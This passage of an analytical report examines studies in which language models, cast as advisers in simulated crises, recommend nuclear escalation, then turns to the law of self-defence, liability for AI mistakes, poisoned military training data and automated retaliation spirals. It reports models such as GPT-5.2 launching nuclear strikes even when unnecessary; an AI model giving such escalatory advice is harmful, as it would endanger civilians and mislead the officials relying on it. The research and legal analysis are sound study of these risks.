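Three of the 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2, and the model looks either restrained or reckless depending on the study. In the third, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) cast models as advisers to a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a game against a state that could not retaliate. He told the models that their leaders expected to win and that a nuclear launch would win immediately.

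| Test | Situation | What GPT-5.2 chose |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | The rival also has nuclear weapons, and there are up to 40 turns | 450 or above in 17% of its games |
| Payne, deadline | The same rival, but the game ends after 12 to 20 turns | 450 or above in every game |
| Touchent | One final move against a state that cannot retaliate | A nuclear launch in all 90 English-language runs |
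| Jensen and colleagues | One question with five options | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

These results are compatible because GPT-5.2's rate of escalation depends on the scenario and instructions, which differed across the three studies. Touchent removed the usual reasons against a launch by leaving out retaliation, later rounds and any mention of civilians. Payne's players risked a nuclear reply. Jensen and colleagues did not tell the models to win, and in some of their scenarios a nuclear threat would make no sense.

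The list of actions a model can choose from affects its recommendations as much as the situation does. Jensen and colleagues offered one peaceful option and four escalatory ones, so a model that answered at random would escalate 80 per cent of the time. Rivera's and Payne's lists contained several peaceful actions, but Payne's rules gave players no reason to use them. Conclusions can also depend on which choices a study scores. In an earlier benchmark, summarised by Elbaum and Panter, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain, while in Jensen and colleagues' test they were least likely to choose nuclear options for the United States. These results do not contradict each other, because the first covers escalation in general, the second covers only nuclear choices, and the models were different.

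The evidence on urgency is just as mixed. In Chupilkin's experiment, a closing "window of opportunity" rarely had a significant effect by itself, while Payne's deadlines greatly changed GPT-5.2's behavior. Chupilkin's window was one of seven listed facts, and a model could ignore it, whereas the deadline in Payne's game determined who won. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. One version of this wording raised the share of nuclear answers for three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points. Urgency seems to matter most when the prompt also implies that waiting means losing.

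### Instructions that reduce escalation

Wording can also reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training, and tried two kinds of change. The first lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. The second added fewer than 50 words to the instructions. They ran each version ten times.

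| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Write down how to balance aims against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Write down ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a short summary of research on escalation to the prompt cut the score by only 8 per cent. Background knowledge seems to have helped much less than an instruction to apply it. When instructed to consider de-escalation, the model took no nuclear actions, though these had been rare to begin with.

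Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model and one scenario are weak evidence for that conclusion. The untrained model may have been the easiest to restrain, rather than the hardest as they expected, because its choices varied so much. Lowering the temperature makes a model stick to its most likely answer. This helps if extreme answers are rare, but it would not restrain GPT-5.2, which chose to launch every time in Touchent's game.

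Asking a model to reason more carefully can even make it more likely to launch. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs. The rate rose to 93 per cent when Touchent told it to write out all its analysis in English. Elbaum and Panter had directed the model's attention to risk, while Touchent's instruction left it to analyse a game whose stated aim was to win. When he told Sonnet to reason in Japanese about the same English prompt, the rate fell to 37 per cent, and its reasoning often mentioned civilians and moral consequences that the prompt had left out.

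The language effect appeared in all three Claude models and in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not in the other five models tested. An agency could hardly rely on the effect, but it shows that officials who ask the same model the same question in two languages could get opposite advice, and that a safety test in English may not apply to an ally's version in another language.

Advice to escalate less is also not always better. Elbaum and Panter note that their game doesn't measure whether a country achieved its aims. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back and its opponents took advantage. An escalation score doesn't measure whether advice would be sound for a government facing a real attack.

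### From games to real advice

There is good evidence that language models escalate in simulated crises. Several teams have found this with different models and designs, though the rates vary too much for a general figure to be meaningful. Touchent ran his tests on 1 March 2026 with models that were then among the newest, including Claude Opus 4.6, so the behaviour is not confined to the models of 2023.

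It is much less certain that models would give escalatory advice in real use. A staff officer would probably attach documents, ask an open question and follow it up. The multiple-choice test by Jensen and colleagues leaves out private signals to the adversary, consultation with allies and requests for more information, which are a large part of what an adviser might suggest. The researchers point out that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic model and should have its own tests. Touchent had to present his scenario as a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) makes no claim about real states and presents its results mainly as a contribution to method.

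None of this shows that real advice would be safer. A ministry's prompt could be as one-sided as Touchent's. According to *WARBENCH* (2026), evaluations of language models for military use rely mostly on measures of tactical success, which could reward a system for recommending attacks. A better test would give an agency's own system the papers from a past crisis that the model could not have learned about in training, and compare its advice with what the analysts wrote at the time. This would measure the system's advice, though it would not show whether the system or the analysts were right.

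These simulations provide almost no evidence on whether leaders would follow escalatory advice, because the models made the choices and no leader had to act on them. Experiments on how people respond to a machine's advice are better evidence, and they found both too much trust and too little. Because models are inconsistent, someone who wants a particular answer may be able to get it just by repeating the same question. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of runs. An aide who asked five times would have about a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one such recommendation, and could show the president that one and leave out the rest.

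### Whether models weigh alternatives to force

Force is necessary only if no reasonable alternative would meet the threat. A model could be cautious on average and still give poor advice about necessity if its caution did not depend on whether the alternatives would work.

Most of the tests cannot detect this. None of Chupilkin's seven features covers whether inspections or talks might succeed, or how strong the evidence of a threat is. In his story about a preemptive war, intelligence services always warn that the other country "may be rebuilding" its weapons, and the model can only give a number for or against invading. Payne's scenarios often include the claim that waiting would be disastrous, which settles much of the question before the model answers. Jensen and colleagues count giving in, waiting and negotiating all as "no escalation".

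When Jensen and colleagues added a "none of the above" option to a small sample of prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all four subjects in the benchmark, the models' own proposals tended to combine the listed options or attach conditions, for example diplomacy backed by pressure. So models can suggest alternatives if the format allows them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts Rivera's design to measure legal risk and moral harm, which suggests that researchers could build necessity into a simulation too.

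Touchent's game comes closest to testing this. He varied how badly the model's side needed the nuclear strike. In one version, the model's side was losing and could win only by launching. In another, the two sides were level, and in a third, the model's side was ahead and would win without launching. He ran each version 30 times.

| Model (English prompts) | Launches when losing | When level | When already winning |
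|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Opus launched only when no other option would win. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max launched whether or not it was necessary. Haiku launched more often when the sides were level than when it was losing, which is hard to explain if its choice depended on need.

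But a state may need a strike to win without needing it to stop an attack. The states in Touchent's game are competing for a fictional mineral, and destroying a country to avoid losing a share of the mineral would be unnecessary in any legal or moral sense. By that standard, Opus failed in 90 per cent of the runs in which it was losing. The opponent had already reached full-scale conventional war, and in the examples Touchent prints, the models that held back from a nuclear strike chose full-scale conventional war too. The game therefore tests whether a state already at war will use nuclear weapons, rather than whether it would start a war.

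A more direct test would keep the threat the same and change only the alternatives to force. Researchers could write two versions of a scenario that describe a neighbour's suspected weapons site in identical words. In one version inspectors can enter within a week, and in the other the neighbour has expelled them. The model could recommend a strike, an inspection, further intelligence work or anything else. If it recommended a strike equally often in both versions, its advice would not depend on whether force was necessary, even if it rarely recommended a strike.

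## Necessity, imminence and mistake in the law on force

A government with good evidence of a threat still has to ask whether the law allows it to strike. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence. A state may use force abroad if the Security Council authorises it or the other government consents. Otherwise it has to rely on Article 51, which preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and requires the state to report its action to the Council immediately. Khachatryan (2026) remarks in *The Best Available Self-Defense* that few rules of international law are so settled in principle and so contested in application.

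Customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding, also requires force to be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary only if peaceful means would not deal with the threat. It is proportionate only if the state uses no more than it needs to stop the attack. That may be more or less force than the attacker used.

### From the Caroline to the "last window"

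In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and destroyed the Caroline, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. More than three years later the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still treat his words as the classic test for striking before being attacked.

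Under Webster's test, a state may strike first only if it has no time to think, so a government whose software gives it three weeks' notice of an attack has a weaker case for striking at once than one that learns of the attack just before it comes. If a rival's forces get faster and the notice shrinks to minutes, the legal case becomes stronger when leaders are least able to check whether the attack is real.

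On the most restrictive reading of Article 51, a state may not use force in self-defence until an armed attack has begun. Supporters point to the words "if an armed attack occurs" and to the Charter's purpose, which was to stop governments from deciding for themselves when war was justified. A prediction of an attack can be wrong, and a war started because of it cannot be undone. Many states, including the United States, accept anticipatory self-defence, meaning force against an imminent attack. But Martin, in *On Iranian Gunboats*, thinks this acceptance is not universal, because the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 countries, still resists expansive readings of Article 51.

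Supporters of a more permissive reading argue that the word "inherent" shows the right existed before the Charter, and so came with the older freedom to forestall an attack. They also doubt that closeness in time is what matters, because a missile or cyber attack might destroy a country's means of defending itself, and its last chance to stop the attack could come weeks earlier. On this view a state may act in its "last window of opportunity". Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025) explains that the test is still demanding, since the state must have exhausted other remedies and have far more than a speculative expectation of attack. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, the lawyers Schmitt and Tsagourias argued that this test was already law. Milanovic and Haque disagreed, and the Opinio Juris article supports their position.

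Preventive self-defence goes further still, because the state strikes a capability before anyone has decided to use it. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* recounts that the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* reports that the United States, which joined the condemnation, argued that another state's capacity to do harm could not by itself justify force, and that it has never formally adopted the preventive theory, even for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

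Both readings are troubling. Under the most restrictive view, a government that watches its neighbour fuel a missile would have to wait for the launch, which few governments would do. The permissive view lets the state that wants to strike judge when its last chance to defend itself is about to pass. Two frightened rivals could each reach that judgement in good faith, and each one's preparations to strike first would give the other good evidence that an attack was coming.

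### An 80 per cent chance of attack

A government's warning system might give an 80 per cent chance that a neighbour will attack within three weeks. Even if that figure were sound, and the earlier problems with false alarms did not apply, the government would know much less than it needs to before it could lawfully strike.

The figure doesn't show whether the neighbour has decided to attack. It might be made up as follows (all the numbers in this example are invented). There is a 20 per cent chance that the neighbour's leaders will attack whatever happens, a 75 per cent chance that they will attack only if talks over a disputed border fail, and a 5 per cent chance that they are bluffing. The system expects the talks to fail with a probability of 80 per cent:

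chance of attack = 0.20 + (0.75 × 0.80) = 80 per cent

If a better offer cut the chance of failure to 20 per cent, the chance of attack would fall to 0.20 + (0.75 × 0.20), or 35 per cent. Most of the danger came from the neighbour's intention to attack only if the talks failed, and the government has some control over whether they fail.

Timing is just as unclear. If the attack is equally likely on any of the 21 days, there is about a 27 per cent chance of it in the first week, so waiting a week is a serious risk. Even if that week passed quietly, the chance of an attack in the remaining two weeks would still be about 73 per cent. But if the neighbour can't cross the river until its bridging equipment arrives on day 15, the government can wait two weeks at almost no risk. Both cases fit the same forecast, and under Webster's test the government could not strike on the first day in either.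 The last-window test depends on when the government would lose its chance of an effective defence. If the neighbour were due to scatter its missile launchers on day 3, a supporter of that test could argue that the window closed then, and an opponent would reply that the attack was still up to 18 days away.

Whether force is necessary depends on the alternatives to it, and a forecast of what will happen if nothing changes does not cover them. The cabinet needs a separate estimate for each option.

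| What the government does | Chance that the neighbour attacks (invented) |
|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 80% |
| Publishes its evidence and reinforces the border | 50% |
| Makes a better offer through a mediator | 35% |
| Does both | 25% |
| Strikes first | The government has started the war itself |

Even 25 per cent is an alarming risk, and the law sets no percentage at which a state may stop trying other means. But the government can often try them one after another. It could spend ten days on talks and then reassess, provided that it could still defend itself afterwards. Even a forecast of 100 per cent would not settle whether the state may strike first. If reinforced troops could stop the invasion at the border, the state could wait and then fight with a clear right of self-defence. The best objection from supporters of the permissive reading is that no government must let its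 attacker strike first, especially if that strike would kill thousands of people. But this argument depends on how severe the attack would be, and the 80 per cent figure covers both a border raid and a full invasion.

The likely scale of the attack also matters for proportionality. Stopping a raid might take one strike on a staging base, while stopping an invasion could take weeks of bombing. Deeks and colleagues point out that a proportionality assessment has to weigh the overall harm to the other country against the aims of the defence, and so needs a far more sophisticated model than the ones militaries use to estimate damage around a single target. They thought an effective solution might still be only a matter of time.

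Someone also has to check the figure, usually by testing whether events given an 80 per cent chance happen about 80 per cent of the time, which is known as calibration. If the system had issued ten such warnings and eight came true, that record would not be enough to distinguish it from a worse system whose warnings came true only 60 per cent of the time, because the worse system would get eight or more right about one time in six. Hardly any government will have even ten comparable cases. Parliament and the Security Council would be even less able to check the figure, because they would probably see neither the record nor the data.

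The forecast may also have a view of the law built into it, which a minister who reads "80 per cent" would not see. Somebody decided whether a cyber intrusion or a skirmish counted as an "attack" in the training data. Deeks and colleagues expect states that are reluctant to use force to train their systems on different examples from states that are readier to use it, and they note that a country's legal position can change with its government. Programmers, who seldom have legal training, would have to turn contested ideas such as necessity into precise code and then keep revising it.

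Better prediction could change the law's effect in either direction. It could widen claims of imminence, since a government that can forecast an attack three months ahead may start to call that attack imminent. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, warned of something similar in an article reported by The Tribune's *Araghchi asserts Iranian right to self-defense* in November 2026. He asked what would remain of the legal order if states could attack based on their own assessments of possible future threats. He was arguing his own country's case, but the question is fair.

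Earlier warning also gives diplomats more time, and a state with three months to prevent a war will find it hard to argue that it had no choice of means. The American government used its early warning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine to publish intelligence, threaten sanctions and talk to Moscow, and it did not claim a right to strike the Russian army first. Russia's nuclear weapons were reason enough for that restraint, so the case shows only that a confident forecast need not lead to force. A government with the same warning about a weak neighbour might choose to strike first.

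### When the system is wrong

A state that strikes because of a false warning has attacked a country that was not attacking it. Ashley Deeks, one of the three lawyers who wrote about the subject in 2018, has since examined who is responsible when AI causes the mistake. She summarised her account in a brief for Erskine's policy report. Her conclusions are tentative because states and scholars have said little about factual mistakes in self-defence, even without AI.

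The basic disagreement is whether a mistake can ever excuse a state. Article 51 can be read strictly, so that a state has no right of self-defence unless there really was an attack, however careful the state had been. *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) reaches a strict conclusion about the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down in January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. The forces had reportedly mistaken it for a missile. A more lenient rule could excuse any honest mistake, or only an honest mistake that was also reasonable. Some state practice supports leniency. After the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that such a mistake might not make it legally responsible, and several other governments seemed to agree.

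Deeks tentatively adopts the standard of an honest and objectively reasonable mistake. She would require the state that used force to prove that its mistake met this standard. Because AI is new in this setting and the harm could be so great, she also wants states to require very high confidence in a system's performance, hire friendly hackers to attack it, and test it against a hostile system before they deploy it. If states think a reasonable government needn't take these steps, she proposes a higher standard of "abundance of caution" that would require them.

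She applies the standards to three imaginary accidents, all involving armed underwater vehicles that can fire without a fresh human decision.

| What goes wrong | If a reasonable mistake is an excuse | If the state must also make the extra checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor training or testing.** State A's vehicles misread two of B's warships, which are passing lawfully through A's waters, and sink them | A may not be responsible if it took reasonable care | A is probably responsible, because the extra tests should have exposed the fault |
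| **Poisoned data.** B has tampered with the training data, and A's vehicles fire on C's cruise ship and naval base | A is probably responsible if B tampered before A's tests, and has a better defence if B did so afterwards | A is probably responsible unless its security was very strong and B's skill was unforeseeable |
| **Interacting systems.** A's vehicles probe B's with sonar, B's jam the sonar, A's fire warning shots, and B's sink them | Both probably acted unreasonably, because such encounters are now foreseeable | The same, with less room for doubt |

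In the poisoning case, B may be responsible too. If B could foresee that A's vehicles would fire missiles, there is a good argument that it caused an unlawful use of force against C. Otherwise, it probably committed only the lesser wrong of interfering in A's affairs. Deeks and colleagues earlier described a more deliberate version, in which an attacker works through computers in a third country so that the victim's automatic defences hit that country and start a war between it and the victim.

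If a reasonable mistake is an excuse, how a government decided to use force matters a great deal, and a court would want to know how the state had chosen its data and what its testers had found. Under strict liability, AI makes no difference, because a court would judge only the use of force and not how the government decided on it.

Whether a mistake can be excused also depends on how much time there was to decide. Marko Milanovic would tentatively allow the excuse only for reactions on the spot, in the conditions that Webster described. A missile crew with four minutes to decide might qualify. An underwater vehicle reacts in seconds, but its designers had years to consider what it might encounter. A cabinet with an 80 per cent forecast and three weeks to spare could hardly claim it had no chance to check. A system that gives leaders more time may therefore also remove their excuse for a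 mistake. That seems right, though a government that expects to make mistakes would then have a reason to prefer less warning.

Strict liability clearly helps victims, who wouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside a secret programme. But it also treats a careful government that suffered a freak accident much like an aggressor, and calling the accident "aggression" may make the injured state more inclined to hit back. Deeks thinks that a rough agreement among states before an accident would make their reactions more predictable. In the poisoning case, C would have to ask whether force was necessary, and should conclude that it was unnecessary if it believed A's account of the malfunction. A would therefore need to contact C at once and perhaps hand over records from the vehicles.

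Deeks therefore advises the Australian defence department to write contracts that let it see a supplier's data and training process, and to be open about its reviews after an error. She also advises it to hesitate to replace people with a system unless the system is more accurate than they are, since an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's.

### What states disclose

A state that wants to prove its mistake was reasonable must be able to explain how it reached its judgement. Article 51 requires much less. It obliges a state to report the measures it has taken but doesn't mention evidence.

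Washington's report on the war it began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how little detail a government may offer to justify using force. In the two-page *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (United States Mission to the United Nations, 2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz told the Security Council that the United States was defending its forces, its allies and shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and that the war was the latest stage of an ongoing conflict. He wrote that any analysis of imminence had to take account of decades of Iranian conduct, going back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. He added that Iran had greatly expanded its missile production and that peaceful measures had been "attempted and exhausted". He did not identify a planned attack or a date, and he cited no intelligence assessment or estimate of probability.

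In a critique published by Just Security, a lawyer who had helped draft such letters for the American government replied that Omani mediators had expected technical talks to continue the following week, which makes it hard to believe that diplomacy was exhausted. He also cited the head of the US National Counterterrorism Center, who resigned in March and wrote that Iran had posed no imminent threat. He argued that the claim of a continuing conflict confuses two bodies of law. Whether an armed conflict exists determines which rules govern the fighting, but not whether a state may lawfully resume fighting after a ceasefire.

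The administration's defenders dispute this. The U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), an opinion by its legal adviser, describes the war as one more round of a conflict in which the United States was defending both itself and Israel, at Israel's request. JINSA, a Washington advocacy group, quotes Brian Egan, who held the same post under President Obama, as saying that a state which has lawfully used force against an armed group need not reassess imminence before every later action, as long as hostilities have not ended. If the same rule covered Iran, Washington would not have needed to show that a new attack was coming. The dispute then depends on whether hostilities had ended with the ceasefire of June 2025, and on whether a rule stated for armed groups extends to a country. Another contributor to Just Security thinks many critics have been more certain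 than such a complicated history allows.

The legal adviser's opinion appeared on 21 April, almost two months into the war. ThePrint reported that the department posted it on its website but, unlike most of its statements, did not send it to the media. A separate article in Just Security called the reasoning unpersuasive but welcomed the opinion's publication.

If an AI system had produced the judgement that Iran was about to attack, the March letter could have read exactly as it did. Other governments already learn so little about the analysis behind a war that an opaque model would hardly reduce what they are told. Officials inside the government and investigators in later inquiries would lose information about how the judgement was reached.

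Opacity would be a bigger problem if a government wanted to convince others. In October 1962 the American ambassador showed the Security Council photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. In February 2003 Colin Powell, then secretary of state, played the Council recordings of intercepted conversations about Iraqi weapons. Much of Powell's case turned out to be wrong, but because he had set it out in detail, others could later establish which claims had failed and why. A score of 80 per cent is much harder to examine in this way. Deeks and colleagues also suggested that a system built to explain its recommendations might help a state explain its decision. That depends on whether the system's explanation reflects what produced the score.

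Without exposing its sources, a government could disclose what its system counted as an attack, how often earlier warnings at the same level had come true, and which alternatives to force its officials had examined.

### Renic's case against forecasting war

A lawful war can still be a terrible idea. In the just war tradition, a body of moral thought about when and how to fight, a government should go to war only if it has a reasonable prospect of success, because a hopeless war kills people for nothing. A newer principle discourages limited force, such as a single air strike, when it is likely to escalate into open war. Both principles call for estimates about the future, but Renic (2026) argues in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* that this does not make them well suited to AI.

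1. Leaders judge their chances badly, often because of anger, fear or overconfidence, and forecasting software seems to offer a remedy.
2. To forecast success, the software needs comparable past wars and a common meaning of "success", and it has neither.
3. Much of what decides a war, such as will, morale and luck, resists measurement.
4. Leaders who rely on the forecasts will trust them too much and concentrate on what the software can measure, at the expense of moral and political questions about what the war is for.
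5. When the choice is about limited force, working with such systems may also make people readier to act than to wait.
6. AI is therefore likely to weaken the judgement that a responsible decision about force requires.

The first premise is a concession, in which Renic describes the human record as dismal. He illustrates the second with Ukraine, where success might mean recovering Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent country. Training a system on other wars would not establish which of these to count as success. Vietnam supports both the third and fourth premises. American officials relied on statistics such as enemy body counts, many of them inaccurate, and underestimated how long the other side would keep fighting.

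Libya is Renic's most telling case for the fourth premise. A good forecasting system in 2011 would surely have predicted, correctly, that NATO would defeat Muammar Gaddafi's forces, but it would not have helped anyone work out what kind of country would be left. He thinks success should include a just peace, and that what such a peace is and how much may be sacrificed for it are not technical questions.

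The fifth premise has the least support. It rests on research about how interfaces form habits and on disputed reports about Israel's Lavender system, which concern target selection in a war already under way. A cabinet considering a single strike has different habits and usually more time.

The best reply is that leaders are overconfident, but accurate estimates might make them more cautious. A president who feels sure of a quick victory might hesitate if a system with a good record estimated the chance at 40 per cent. Escalation is an even better example, because people tend to judge each limited strike by itself. If every strike has a 10 per cent chance of starting a wider war, and the chances are independent, a series of five has a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of starting one. An adviser who said so at the first meeting would be encouraging restraint. Holmes and Wheeler's hope that AI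 could help leaders recognise an adversary's fear also suggests that AI could encourage restraint.

This reply also deals with part of the second premise. A forecaster must define an outcome before estimating its probability, so asking for a forecast could force a government to say what it means by success. In 2011, officials could have asked for separate forecasts of whether Gaddafi would fall and whether Libya would have one working government three years later. The two probabilities might have been very far apart, and the gap would have raised the moral question that Renic fears leaders will forget.

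But they would have had to ask for the second number, and the software would not have required them to. A pessimistic forecast can also wrongly discourage a state from defending itself. In February 2022 many Western and Russian experts expected Ukraine to fall within days, and a system trained on the same evidence might well have advised Kyiv to give in.

The reply is more convincing for forecasts of escalation than for forecasts of success. Historians and political scientists have catalogued more than 2,000 military disputes between states since 1816, most of which stopped short of war, so a forecaster has cases to learn from and some chance of showing that it is well calibrated. Far fewer wars have been fought for a comparable political aim. Renic's first recommendation is to leave "slack" in the process, meaning time for people to weigh political, legal and moral considerations, even though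 this makes the decision less efficient. People would need that time to use a forecast too, because if the president hears "40 per cent" in a two-minute briefing, nobody will have the chance to ask him what he would count as winning.

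## Automated defence and nuclear warning

The crew of a warship with a missile less than a minute away does not have the extra time that Renic wants. Governments handle such cases by deciding beforehand what a machine may do without human approval. Leaders would have a few more minutes in a nuclear attack, and they have kept the launch decision for themselves, but AI can still change the warning they receive.

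### What a government authorises in advance

The rules for automated self-defence set out what the sensors must detect, where and when the system may respond, and what it may hit. For example, the guns that many warships carry as a last defence can fire automatically at anything flying towards the ship fast enough to be a missile. The crew turns this mode on when it expects an attack and can turn it off.

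Whether the response could begin a war depends mostly on what the system may hit.

| Attack | Response that stays at home | Response that reaches the other state |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | Destroy the missile in flight | Fire at the launcher |
| Drone | Jam it or shoot it down over one's own territory | Strike the base or ship that controls it |
| Cyber attack | Block the traffic or disconnect the network | Damage the attacker's equipment with code planted there earlier |

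When an automated response is limited to the state's own defences, a false alarm usually wastes an interceptor or cuts off a network for an hour, though defensive weapons can also kill the wrong people, as when a Patriot battery shot down a British jet in 2003. A false alarm that triggers a response against another state results in an attack on a country that did nothing.

Even when an attack is real, people may decide not to respond. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump prepared to strike Iranian sites in return, then called it off. He said he had learned that about 150 people might die, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of a drone. An automatic rule to destroy the battery that fired would have killed its crew before anyone made that comparison.

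Ashley Deeks treats such rules as a way of delegating the power to start a war. UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor* reports that she compares them with powers presidents have given to officers. Eisenhower gave seven military officials authority to launch nuclear weapons, and recent presidents have let the military carry out offensive cyber operations without asking for their approval. Deeks worries that delegation weakens civilian command, may let the agent do something the president didn't intend, and may hide who made the decision. She wants Congress to pass laws requiring strong oversight, and asks whether it could at least make presidents report delegations, which are often classified.

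An officer with delegated authority can notice that the situation isn't the one the president had in mind and call to check, whereas a machine applies the rule. The machine's advantage is that engineers can test it thousands of times before anyone relies on it, which nobody can do with an officer's judgement. But the tests cover only the situations the engineers thought of, and the behaviour of an adversary's automated system is among the hardest things to anticipate.

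### When two systems respond to each other

In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same textbook about flies. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Both programs followed their owners' instructions, and each round of repricing multiplied the price by about 1.27 until it passed $23 million before anybody stepped in.

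If one side's automated system retaliates with *a* times the force it detects, and the other's with *b* times, each round multiplies the force by *a* × *b*. The exchange grows if the product is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. If each system responded with 20 per cent more force than it detected, the force would multiply by 1.44 each round, or about 38 times over ten rounds. If each responded with 20 per cent less, the force would fall to about 1 per cent of its initial level over the same period. Even a system designed to match an attack exactly will escalate if it overestimates the attack's force.

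Real systems can also respond to one kind of action with a different kind, as Deeks's underwater vehicles did when sonar led to jamming and then to missiles. In this invented example, states A and B have a border dispute, and both have set their defences to operate automatically.

1. **0 seconds.** A hacker who works for neither government probes A's air-defence network through a computer in B. A's software disables that computer.
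2. **3 seconds.** The computer also carried data for one of B's radars, which goes dark. B's software treats the loss as preparation for an air raid and switches on the targeting radars of its missile batteries.
3. **10 seconds.** One of those radars locks on to A's patrol aircraft, which automatically fires a missile that homes in on radar signals.
4. **40 seconds.** B's battery shoots down the missile, then the aircraft that fired it.

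No part malfunctioned, and each rule is sensible by itself, because air raids often begin with the loss of a radar. But none of the rules checks whether the other side is only reacting. A's records would show that the trouble began with a probe from B, and B's would show that it began with an attack on a radar. The incident would probably have ended with a broken computer and an angry telephone call if the missile in step 3 had needed a person's approval.

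Automated escalation could begin with an accident. Deeks (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, retells a scenario in which an Estonian soldier on a border patrol trips and accidentally fires his rifle, and the gunshots set off an armed Russian robot. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, compares the danger to a "flash crash" in financial markets and asks whether there could be a "flash war". During the crash of May 2010, an exchange in Chicago automatically halted trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. No institution can halt two armies the way an exchange can halt all its traders, and a state that pauses only its own defences may fear that the other will take advantage.

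Testing the systems against each other beforehand would expose some of these sequences. In her brief for Erskine's policy report, Deeks suggests that Australia and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) test their AI systems together, both as allies and as adversaries. That could stop allied systems from fighting each other by mistake. Engineers would still have to guess how a likely enemy's system behaves, because the enemy will not provide it for testing.

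### Why faults are hard to foresee

In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) give an engineering explanation of why such guesses fail. They describe three kinds of complexity that AI adds to the decision to use force. Interactive and nonlinear complexity comes from the links between parts. Ten components have 45 possible pairs and a hundred have 4,950, so there are soon more links than anyone can check. A small fault can also have a large effect somewhere unexpected, as when a disabled computer led to the loss of an aircraft.

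Software complexity comes from programs that learn from data and give probable answers. When one of them produces a surprising output, its users may be unable to tell whether it has made an error or detected a rare event. Assaad and Williams add that a machine's unpredictability stays within its purpose and capabilities, so a program that can only block network traffic will never launch a missile. That is true of one machine but offers little reassurance when there are several, since in the border example every system stayed within its limits and the aircraft was still lost.

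Dynamic complexity concerns speed and scale, including the different ages of the data that a system combines. For example, a system might combine a six-hour-old satellite image of bombers on a runway with live intercepts of heavy radio traffic. This would look like a raid about to start, although the bombers may have gone back to their hangars hours ago. The model may also have learned from peacetime data, which would make it least reliable in the kind of crisis the government bought it to handle.

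Assaad and Williams analyse a hypothetical system because they know of no real one that directly supports decisions to use force. Engineers can use their analysis to learn what to look for, but not to estimate how often it would happen.

In 2020 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, in which Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues describe a wargame that offers some early evidence. According to Assaad and Williams's summary, the AI-enabled systems were poor at understanding human signals of deterrence, which made escalation more likely. RAND also reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, and that players changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve.

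Using autonomy to show resolve is risky because a rival can't see a software setting. A government that sets its ships to fire automatically gives up some of its ability to hold back, which might frighten a rival into caution. But the rival may not believe the threat, or may not learn of it until the ships fire.

This was a single game about future technology, and someone had to decide how the imagined machines would behave. It therefore shows a plausible route to accidental escalation, but not how likely that route is. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes wargames and exercises as "crucial, yet insufficient" for nuclear decisions too, because no current model or simulation captures the whole command system in a real crisis.

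### From the sensor to the leader

Nuclear warning starts with satellites that pick up the heat of a rocket's engines. Ground radars detect the missile later, once it has climbed above their horizon. Warning crews compare the satellite and radar data and judge whether the attack is real. Commanders join a conference call and an officer briefs the leader, who chooses a response and confirms his identity with a code. Crews then launch the weapons.

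*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) puts the usual time from launch to impact at less than 30 minutes. The best-known estimates of how long the American stages take come from President Reagan's memoirs and from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of the procedures.

| Stage | Approximate time | Who gives it |
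|---|---|---|
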